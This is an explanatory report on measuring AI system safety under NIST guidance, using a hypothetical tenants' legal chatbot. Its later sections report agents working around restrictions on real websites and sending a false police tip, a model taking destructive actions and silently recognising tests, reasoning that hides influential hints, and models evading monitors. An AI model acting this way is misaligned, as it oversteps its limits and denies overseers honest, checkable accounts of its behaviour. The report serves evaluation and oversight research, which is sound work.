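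Not all those answers are failures, since most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question have a legitimate reason. The lack of a pattern is more worrying, because it suggests that the models' refusals don't depend on how dangerous a question is. An evaluator can check for this by having experts rate each question's risk and benefit before the test, then comparing refusal rates across the ratings.

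Sets of harmful requests also leave out innocent questions that can draw harmful answers, such as wrong advice to stop paying rent. Tests of confabulation are better at finding such answers. If a model detects that blunt, one-line requests are a test, its refusals may not show how it behaves with real users.

### What red teaming can and cannot show

Red teamers search for failures, and a single success shows that a system's safeguards can fail. If a red teamer gets the tenants' chatbot to write a fake court order, the company has a transcript to help fix its safeguards.

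The share of red-team attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often a system will fail in use. Unlike ordinary users, red teamers choose requests they expect to cause a failure, learn from each attempt, and may repeat a successful trick fifty times.

The share can also understate the danger from a determined attacker. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition in which people attacked 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. Just over 60,000 of the 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3%, yet nearly every agent broke most of its rules within 10 to 100 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). For a company worried about persistent attackers, the number of attempts or hours needed for a successful attack is therefore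 more useful than the success rate. The Playbook suggests one such metric, time-to-bypass, for security tests.

When a red team finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard the team tried. Two staff members who try for an afternoon may miss what a specialist would find in ten minutes. The company should record the number of testers, their skill, the time they spent and the access they had. Even then, it can't turn the result into a probability, because nobody knows what share of the possible attacks the team covered.

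### Failures too rare to appear in a test

To estimate how often a failure occurs in use, the company needs a random sample of realistic conversations. A rare failure may not appear in the sample, and the company then has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, that value is very close to

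upper bound ≈ 3 / n

because e^−3 is about 0.05. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean conversations, the company can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 clean conversations.

Even that rate may be too high for a popular product. At ten million uses a day, one failure in 10,000 means 1,000 failures daily. A developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show that the expected number is below one a day.

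A single failure makes the task harder:

| Failures observed | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 63,000 |

If the company finds a failure in its 30,000 conversations and fixes it, the fixed system is a new system and needs its own trials. The company can't remove the failed conversation and keep the bound for zero failures.

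Software can generate 30,000 answers overnight, but someone has to find the failures in them. If a model grader catches only 80% of failures, the company needs 37,500 trials for the same bound. If the grader also wrongly flags 5% of good answers, people have to read about 1,500 false alarms for every 30,000 answers. Rewording the same questions to get more trials doesn't help much, because the trials must be independent.

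The company can run fewer trials if it knows which conversations can produce the failure. Suppose 2% of tenants write about an eviction due within days, and the company is confident that the failure can occur only in those conversations. A failure rate below 1 in 200 among them then means a rate below 1 in 10,000 overall, and 600 trials without a failure are enough to show it. This calculation depends on the assumption that the other 98% are free of this failure.

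### Forecasting from a small test to large-scale use

The rule of three treats each answer as a success or failure. Evaluators can learn more from a test by measuring how close each request came to producing a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this by estimating, for each request, the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour. Evaluators can estimate this probability by repeating the request many times or, if the unwanted behaviour is a specific piece of text, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to that text. The calculation can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling.

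Most requests have a tiny probability, but a few have a larger one, and a larger set of requests is likely to contain a riskier one. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows predictably with the number of requests. They put each probability p on the scale

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and look at the riskiest requests in the test. On this scale, the logarithm of the share of requests above any given level falls roughly along a straight line. They fit the line and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

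Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests. The tenth-riskiest has a 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a fake court order, and the riskiest has a 10⁻⁶ chance. Between these two, the share of requests fell tenfold and the exponent shrank by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line is straight, the exponent shrinks by a quarter again with every tenfold increase in the number of requests:

| Number of requests | Chance of failure for the riskiest one |
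|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵, or 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻²·⁵, or 1 in 340 |

The company would almost certainly have seen no failures in an ordinary test. According to the forecast, a million requests will probably include one with about a 1 in 340 chance of failure, roughly 3,000 times the highest chance for any request in the test.

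Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry, in sets of requests up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test set. A company could therefore test thousands of requests to learn about millions, but a forecast for billions would go beyond this evidence. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones, so the forecast no longer applies if attackers share a new jailbreak after release.

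### Failing safely

The easiest way to test whether a system fails safely is to make it fail. In the Playbook, NIST recommends testing under high load and chaos engineering, in which engineers break parts of a system to see how the rest responds.

The tenants' company could disconnect the chatbot's search tool, give it a two-year-old statute database, or send it ten times the usual number of requests. Before each test, the company should write down what counts as a safe outcome. When the search tool is down, for example, a safe outcome might be that the chatbot says it can't check the current deadline and gives the phone number of an advice line. Stating a deadline from memory without a warning would be unsafe. The company can then list the faults it tried and report the share that led to a safe outcome.

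Stopping can be unsafe. If an agent that files court forms for tenants shuts down halfway through, a tenant may believe the form was filed. In that case, a safe failure includes telling the tenant what the agent has and hasn't done.

MEASURE 2.6 also mentions response times, since some failures end only when people step in. The Playbook suggests practising the incident plan and measuring how long the response takes. The company could plant a fault without telling the staff on duty, then record how long they take to notice it and switch the chatbot off. If 500 tenants an hour use the chatbot and the staff need three and a half hours, about 1,750 tenants could get a faulty answer. Halving the response time would halve that number.

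### Calibration and the limits of knowledge

A system can act sensibly at the limits of its knowledge only if something signals where those limits are. One possible signal is the model's confidence, which evaluators can estimate by asking the model for a percentage, calculating it from token probabilities, or repeating the question and checking how often the answers agree.

To measure calibration, or how well confidence matches the success rate, evaluators sort the answers into bands of similar confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an example with 200 questions about housing law:

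| Average confidence | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 5 points |
| 75% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 10 points |
| 55% | 40 | 16 | 40% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each band. Here it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 8.5 points. The chatbot is overconfident in every band, and the gap is largest in the band where it is least accurate.

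The chatbot's confidence is still useful because it is higher for answers that are more often right. If the chatbot answers every question, 27.5% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only the questions in the top band and passes the rest to a lawyer, its error rate drops to 10%, but the lawyer gets half of the questions. If it also answers those in the middle band, the lawyer gets only a fifth of the questions, but the error rate rises to 19%. The company can plot this trade-off for many thresholds and choose one that fits its risk tolerance and budget for lawyers.

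All these figures come from questions about housing law, so they don't show whether the chatbot's confidence would drop if a tenant asked about immigration, which is the situation MEASURE 2.6 covers. To find out, the company needs to test the chatbot with questions outside its range.

### Testing whether a model declines

An abstention test contains questions that the system should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some leave out a necessary fact, and others rest on a false assumption. For example, if a tenant asks "How long do I have to leave?", the system can't answer correctly without knowing what kind of notice the landlord sent. Evaluators also include answerable questions to check whether the system abstains too often, just as refusal tests include harmless questions to check whether it refuses too often.

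Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 such sets of questions in *AbstentionBench* and tested 20 models on them. They found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and that training models to reason at length made them 24% worse at it on average. Newer models may do better. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, 4%, which shows that at least one newer model seldom guesses when it lacks a fact. But every question in that test has an answer, so the result doesn't show whether the model detects that a tenant has left something out.

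The scoring rule affects how models behave. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks encourage guessing, because they give no points either for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess can therefore only help. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and scoring the answers as follows:

- correct answer: 1 point
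- "I don't know": 0 points
- wrong answer: −t / (1 − t) points

If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t). This is above zero only when c is greater than t, so the model scores best by following the instruction. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, as in Artificial Analysis's net score. At 90%, it loses nine. A tenant who misses a court deadline because of a wrong answer is far worse off than one who has to phone a lawyer, so the tenants' company would probably want a threshold closer to 90%.

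Training a model to pass an abstention test can also teach it to decline too often, or to decline only questions like those in the test. The company should therefore reserve some kinds of out-of-range question for the final test.

### Dangerous capability and marginal risk

Dangerous capability evaluations assess what a model could help a person do if its safeguards failed. Refusal tests can't measure this, because a refusal doesn't show how much help the model could have given. Evaluators therefore often test a version with reduced safeguards.

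The main NIST document on the subject is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as NIST AI 800-1. It is a second draft of voluntary guidelines for developers and was open for public comment until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The draft emphasises marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. For example, a model adds little risk by explaining dangerous information that is already in common library textbooks.

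Benchmarks such as DualChem can measure a model's knowledge, but not its marginal risk. A novice might find the same answer with a search engine, or might be unable to use a correct answer from the model. An uplift study tests both possibilities by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. NIST addresses this method in SP 2400-801, its draft on evaluating uplift, which it released for comment on 24 November 2026.

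### How an uplift study works

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public uplift study in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

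The researchers randomly assigned participants to the two groups so that differences in talent or education would tend to even out. The control group of 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, so the comparison measures access to the models more than skill in using them.

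Participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed them. The researchers had also registered in advance that their main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which prevented them from choosing the most striking result afterwards.

Four people with language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the control group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The study therefore did not show that the models made no difference, because they might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

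Other results favoured the models. On the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome. They conclude that access gave a modest benefit and that an average increase of more than 2.6 times is unlikely.

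### The size problem

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, a difference that a trial with about 75 people per group would usually detect. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% (with a one-sided test at the 5% level). That would be very expensive, since each participant spent up to 156 hours in a laboratory. The problem is worst for the most dangerous tasks, which almost everyone fails with or without help.

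Researchers can get more information from each person by scoring intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did. They can also choose easier or shorter tasks, such as the biology problems in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which people can solve at a computer. Access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one set of virology questions, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277.

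This effect is much clearer than the one in the laboratory trial, but it concerns a different ability. A novice who can answer virology questions with a model's help may still fail at the laboratory work, for example by contaminating the cultures. A computer-based study can show that a model supplies knowledge novices lack, which a developer might reasonably treat as an early warning, but it can't measure how much of the remaining difficulty lies in the practical work.

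### How long an uplift result lasts

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. Developers released new models even during the trial's eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models have come out and partly because better tools or more skilled users could get more out of the models tested.

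A later analysis supports the warning. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. On one task, many participants had failed at a planning step that requires only a computer, and the models had often given them wrong advice. The low success rates therefore do not prove that hands-on skill was the main barrier, as some observers had concluded. The original study counted 56 people with language models as having requested the right materials. Only 29 of them used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been as high as 41%.

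Nobody can know whether the others would have succeeded with a correct plan, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect that new trials could find greater uplift. A developer therefore can't safely cite the 2025 result as evidence about a model released today.

Keeping the control group from using AI is difficult. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI-written answers that search engines now include, and four of their 76 control participants still reported using AI tools occasionally. Researchers also have to decide what the control group represents. A new model might provide a good deal of uplift compared with the internet alone, but little compared with last year's models. If every developer compared its new model with last year's, each release could pass while the total risk kept growing.

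### Harm caused by the tests themselves

Tests of agents and dangerous capabilities can harm people outside the laboratory. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

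In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

The same month, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, from preparation to reporting. Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Uplift studies and capability tests often use both kinds of model.

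The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be implicit, so the false police tip seems to qualify even if nobody had told the model to leave police websites alone. The agencies don't count cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, because the agent was following someone's instructions.

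The agencies recommend that evaluators give agents only the access they need for a test, discard the test infrastructure after a single run, and let agents reach only approved websites through a monitored gateway. Evaluators should also state the limits of the task clearly and have a fast way to stop the agent. The agencies advise them to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a test environment needs more than one barrier. After an incident, evaluators should verify and strengthen containment before they resume testing.

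Model developers may need more help preparing for incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists resources for this preparation as an area for future work.

These precautions make tests less realistic, as CAISI's offline coding tests showed, but evaluators can restore some realism by building copies of the systems the model would use. If the tenants' chatbot can book appointments and send letters, the company could test it with a copy of the lawyers' calendar and a mail server that delivers nothing. If the chatbot then invented an eviction notice, the notice would stay in a log file instead of reaching a tenant.

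## Explainability: whether the model's behaviour can be accounted for

If the tenants' chatbot invents an eviction notice during a test, the log records what it wrote but not what in the conversation led to the notice, so the company can't tell whether its fix will also prevent the next one. In the Playbook's terms, the log provides transparency, which means an account of what happened. MEASURE 2.9 also calls for explainability, which covers how the system produced the output, and interpretability, which covers why.

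NIST suggests deciding how much explanation a system's purpose requires and adapting the explanation to each reader's role, knowledge and skill. For example, the company's developers need to find the cause of a fault, while a tenant needs to know whether to rely on an answer.

### NIST's four principles

NIST worked on this subject before it wrote the AI RMF. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should meet these principles:

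- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience understands the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

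Explanation accuracy is separate from answer accuracy. The chatbot could state the right deadline but give a false account of how it got there. Explanation accuracy can also conflict with meaningfulness, since a complete technical account would be useless to most tenants. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which explains almost nothing about the weather but gets people to take shelter.

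NIST's "Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence" is intended for every kind of AI, but many of its examples are systems with one simple output, such as a loan decision. It illustrates knowledge limits with a bird classifier, which should report that it found no bird in a picture of an apple and decline to name the species in a blurry photograph. Most of the tests of explanation accuracy it describes track the score of a single label or prediction. A chatbot's answer may contain 300 tokens, so an evaluator first has to choose which property of the answer to explain, such as whether it mentions a deadline.

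Language models also meet the first principle too easily. If a tenant asks why the deadline is 14 days, the chatbot will write a clear explanation, which probably meets the second principle as well. But that explanation may not describe the computation that produced "14 days". In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could discuss its explanations with a person and ask questions back. Chatbots now do this routinely, so explanation accuracy has become the hardest of the four principles to check. Knowledge limits are easier to check because evaluators can test calibration and abstention.

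### Counterfactual prompts

In MS-2.9-001, NIST suggests applying and documenting explanation methods such as counterfactual prompts, occlusion or term reduction, gradient-based attributions, surrogate models or model compression, and analysis of embeddings. The Profile doesn't describe these methods or explain how to check their results.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the outcome. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved a loan if the amount had been $16,000 lower. This method doesn't work directly for a language model, because the same prompt can produce different outcomes. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) therefore proposes running each prompt many times and using a classifier to score every output for one property. The explanation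 is the smallest set of words or sentences whose removal moves the combined score past a chosen threshold.

Researchers gave GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" 100 times. The stories were negative in tone on average. When the researchers removed the word "horrible", the average became positive, although the model still wrote many negative stories. The word therefore explains the negative average but not every negative story.

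The tenants' company could use the method on a fault it has noticed. Suppose a tenant writes that they are a student, that their English isn't good and that the landlord has given them an eviction notice because of their dog. The chatbot often discusses the rules on pets and leaves out the deadline for replying to the notice. The company wants to know what would bring the rate of such omissions below 20%. It runs the prompt 200 times as written and 200 times with each part masked:

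| Part of the prompt masked | Answers without the deadline | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 of 200 | 42% |
| Being a student | 80 of 200 | 40% |
| Poor English | 62 of 200 | 31% |
| The dog | 18 of 200 | 9% |

If the tenant hadn't mentioned the dog, the chatbot would have omitted the deadline in fewer than 20% of its answers. Masking the mention of the dog lowers the omission rate by 33 percentage points (95% confidence interval 25 to 41). Poor English may also contribute (11 points, interval 2 to 20), but masking it alone doesn't bring the rate below 20%.

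This doesn't show why the dog matters. The company might guess that any stated reason for the eviction draws the answer away from the deadline, and test that by replacing the dog with noise or unpaid rent. Goethals and colleagues also separate finding a cause from deciding what to do about it. The company can't ask tenants not to mention their pets, but it could instruct the chatbot to begin every answer about a notice with the deadline.

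Too few runs can produce false explanations. In two of their three case studies, Goethals and colleagues ran each version of a prompt only ten times. In one, they looked for words in news headlines that caused models to write right-leaning articles, and counted a word as an explanation if fewer than five of the ten articles leaned right when it was masked. If a headline leads to right-leaning articles 60% of the time and masking a certain word has no effect, there is still a 17% chance that four or fewer of the next ten articles will lean right, making the word look like an explanation. With ten such words, the chance of at least one false explanation is 84%. An evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison with fresh runs before accepting the result. They should also try replacing the masked words with neutral ones, because the mask itself, in this case a row of underscores, may be what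 changes the output.

### Occlusion and gradients

In occlusion, the evaluator removes one part of the input at a time and scores each part by how much the output changes. If the probability of the answer "14 days" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without the sentence about unpaid rent, that sentence gets a score of 0.6. Occlusion scores every part this way, whereas a counterfactual identifies only the parts that are enough to cross a threshold.

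Occlusion fails when the input repeats information. If two sentences both mention the unpaid rent, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory, avoids this by averaging each part's effect over every order in which the parts could be added. Whichever of the two sentences is added first raises the probability by 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.3. Twenty sentences have more than a million possible combinations, so evaluators test only a sample.

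Gradient-based attribution estimates the same kind of score from inside the model. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The evaluator calculates how much a tiny change in those numbers would change the log probability of a chosen output token, and combines the results for each input token:

attribution of token i = x_i · ∂ log P / ∂x_i

Here x_i is the embedding of token i and P is the probability of the chosen output token. The method is fast because one calculation scores every input token, but it requires access to the model's weights, which the tenants' company doesn't have. It also explains only one output token at a time, and a tiny change to a word's embedding can have a different effect from removing the word.

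Evaluators can check either method by deleting the highest-scoring parts first and seeing whether the probability falls faster than when they delete parts at random. Phillips and colleagues describe this test for images, with pixels in place of words. The probability may also fall sharply because the damaged input is unlike anything in the training data. Some researchers have addressed this by retraining the system without the important pixels, which would be far too expensive for a large language model. Another test replaces some of the model's weights with random ones. If the explanation still highlights the same words, it depends on the text and not on what the model has learned.

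### Surrogate models and embeddings

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. LIME, a common method, queries the system with many variations of one input and fits a simple formula to the results. For the tenants' chatbot, the formula might show that words about court dates make a referral to a lawyer more likely, but it would apply only to messages similar to the one tested. A surrogate for the whole system, such as a decision tree, would have to cover every kind of message, and no small tree could reproduce the chatbot's full answers. Model compression trains a smaller neural network to imitate the chatbot, but that network would still be hard to understand.

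Evaluators measure a surrogate model's fidelity, which is how often its predictions match the original model's outputs on new inputs. They need to compare this figure with the fidelity of always predicting the most common output. If a chatbot refers 88% of tenants to a lawyer, a surrogate that always predicts a referral has a fidelity of 88% but doesn't explain why the chatbot refers some tenants and not others.

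A high-fidelity surrogate can also mislead. Phillips and colleagues describe an attack in which a developer wraps a biased classifier in software that detects LIME's artificial queries and answers them differently. The explanation looks harmless while the system still discriminates against real people. An assessor who relies on a vendor's surrogate should therefore check it on real inputs too.

An evaluator can analyse a model's embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent words, sentences or whole messages. The evaluator can check whether questions that need the same answer have similar embeddings, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a property from the embeddings. A probe might detect from the chatbot's internal numbers whether a tenant's notice has already expired. This would show that the information is present, but not that the chatbot uses it. To test whether it does,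 an evaluator with access to the model can alter the relevant numbers and see whether the answer changes.

### The model's account of its own reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This is the most convenient explanation available because anyone can read it, but its value depends on its faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process, which Phillips and colleagues call explanation accuracy.

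Nobody can observe the reasoning process directly, so researchers plant a cause and check whether the model reports it. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to one answer, and select the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint might be a remark that the user favours option B, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. The score is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

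Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* made well known an experiment that adds six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and checks whether models acknowledge the hints that change their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

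Both models are now old. Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The share of influential hints acknowledged in the reasoning ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the model family and training method predicted it better than size did. The share also varied by type of hint, and was only 53.9% across all the models for hints about what the user believed.

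These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgement is scored. In related work on the same 10,276 switched answers, Young found that three scoring methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints about the user's opinion, agreement between methods (kappa) was as low as 0.06, hardly better than chance. To show that a new model is more faithful than the last one, a developer therefore has to score both with the same method.

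Multiple-choice questions can also make a model appear to hide a hint's influence when the hint had none. With four options, a model that changes its answer at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this error by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and by hinting only at wrong answers.

Researchers can also edit the model's written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that text. According to the thesis, different tests of faithfulness can lead to different conclusions, and nobody has settled which test is valid.

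### Hidden influences in agents

An agent can be influenced by a document or a tool. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* on 15 models with published weights, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters. They gave the models questions on which people disagree, along with a cue to the user's own views. The cue appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, and was either a direct summary ("explicit") or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference.

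They then measured how often an answer matched the preference (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often the reasoning behind such an answer stated the decision to adapt to it (the verbalised commitment rate, VCR). The share of answers that followed the preference without any such statement is

unverbalised adoption = CFR × (1 − VCR)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning admits this in 60% of them, the result is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

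All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool, and also when they had to infer it. The gap between preferences given in the user's message and those given by the tool ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Some answers probably matched the preference by chance, because every question appeared with preferences on both sides. The researchers limited this by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue.

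If the chatbot reads tenants' emails as well as typed messages, the tenants' company should plant influences in both when it runs the hint test.

Tenants will usually see only the answer. In a keyword search, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their visible answers. Young concludes that the models suppress mention of the hints, but the answers may leave them out because nobody asked about them. Either way, the company can't treat an explanation in the answer as equivalent to the reasoning behind it. Some providers also don't show customers the full reasoning.

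### Monitoring without full faithfulness

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that most practical purposes require monitorability rather than faithfulness. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes. A chain of thought can leave out most of the computation and still reveal that an agent plans to disable a test. OpenAI has committed to reporting monitorability in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models, and has added results for several older ones.

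The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI explains that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to try. It found no sign of reasoning concealed in apparently unrelated text, and in its tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. A model can therefore behave better than its predecessor and still be harder to check. Evidence about an older model's reasoning can't support the release of a newer one.

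### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify what a network's internal activity represents and how one step leads to the next. This can reveal what a model's written reasoning leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on "Reasoning Theater", in which probes of a model's internal activity showed that it had settled on an answer early but kept generating reasoning.

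Anthropic has used such methods in audits before release. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The model's internal activity indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out, so clearer instructions about what is forbidden may not help as they would with a simple misunderstanding. The audit also found that the model often recognised a test, or reasoned about how it would be graded, without always saying so, which means that searching the transcripts alone would have underestimated how often this happened.

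Part of the reason may be how these models work. In a July 2026 summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic states that Claude can report on only a small set of its internal representations, while much more of its processing is automatic. If so, even a model trained to be completely candid would give incomplete explanations.

Most researchers have long considered individual neurons poor units for explaining a network's behaviour, because a neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts and a concept may be spread over many neurons. They often train additional networks to separate the concepts into units called features, but these networks introduce errors.

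Knowing what each feature represents is not enough to explain an answer that depends on thousands of them. A feature's label is also a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing the feature's activity and observing the effect on the output. Auditors who find no sign of a dangerous tendency may have looked in the wrong place. Internal evidence is therefore most useful before release when it reveals a specific problem or casts doubt on a good test result. The tenants' company can't produce this evidence for a rented model, so it has to rely on what the provider publishes.

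### Whether explanations help people

An accurate explanation may still not help its readers. Phillips and colleagues review several ways to measure usefulness. In forward simulation, people predict what the system will do with a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict how the output would change if the input changed. The tenants' company could show people an answer about a notice delivered by hand and ask whether the chatbot would give the same deadline for one sent by email. If people who also see an explanation predict no better than those who don't, they have learned little about the system from the explanation.

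Other studies measure how well people perform a task. Lai and Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones, with and without a machine's explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate house prices with a model's help and predict the model's own estimate. Phillips and colleagues report that a less transparent model could produce better results than a more transparent one, perhaps because the extra detail overloaded people. Anderson and colleagues explained a game-playing agent's actions to people with no training in AI. Participants saw no explanation, one of two kinds, or both, and did best overall with both. More explanation can help or hinder people, so a developer has to test the particular design.

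All these studies date from 2021 or earlier and concern systems with simple outputs. For a chatbot, the most relevant measure is probably whether its explanations help people catch its errors. Suppose reviewers check 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. They catch 12 of the errors unaided and 16 when each claim links to the statute, but only 9 when the chatbot adds a paragraph defending its answer. The paragraph would be worse than no explanation, because it makes wrong answers more convincing. The company should also count how many correct answers the reviewers reject, since an explanation that makes them suspicious of every answer would also raise the number of errors caught.

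Twenty errors are too few for a firm conclusion. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 80%, the company would need about 80 wrong answers in each group, and more if each reviewer judges several.

Researchers have developed satisfaction scales that ask people whether they liked an explanation. These are easier to use than a test of prediction or error detection, but they can't replace one because a fluent false explanation can score well.

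### Documenting the model

Phillips and colleagues count a system's design, data and workflow as part of its process, so documentation is itself a kind of explanation. It describes the system as a whole instead of a particular answer. MS-2.9-002 lists what to document, and the tenants' company can supply only part of it:

| Details to document | Who can supply them |
|---|---|
| Proposed use, value to the organisation, assumptions and limitations | The company |
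| Ethical considerations and legal requirements | The company |
| Evaluation data | The company for its own tests, the provider for the model's |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval (looking up documents to use in an answer) | The company for what it has added |
| How the training data was collected, where it came from and its quality | Mostly the provider |
| Architecture, training algorithms and objectives, use of human feedback in training | The provider |

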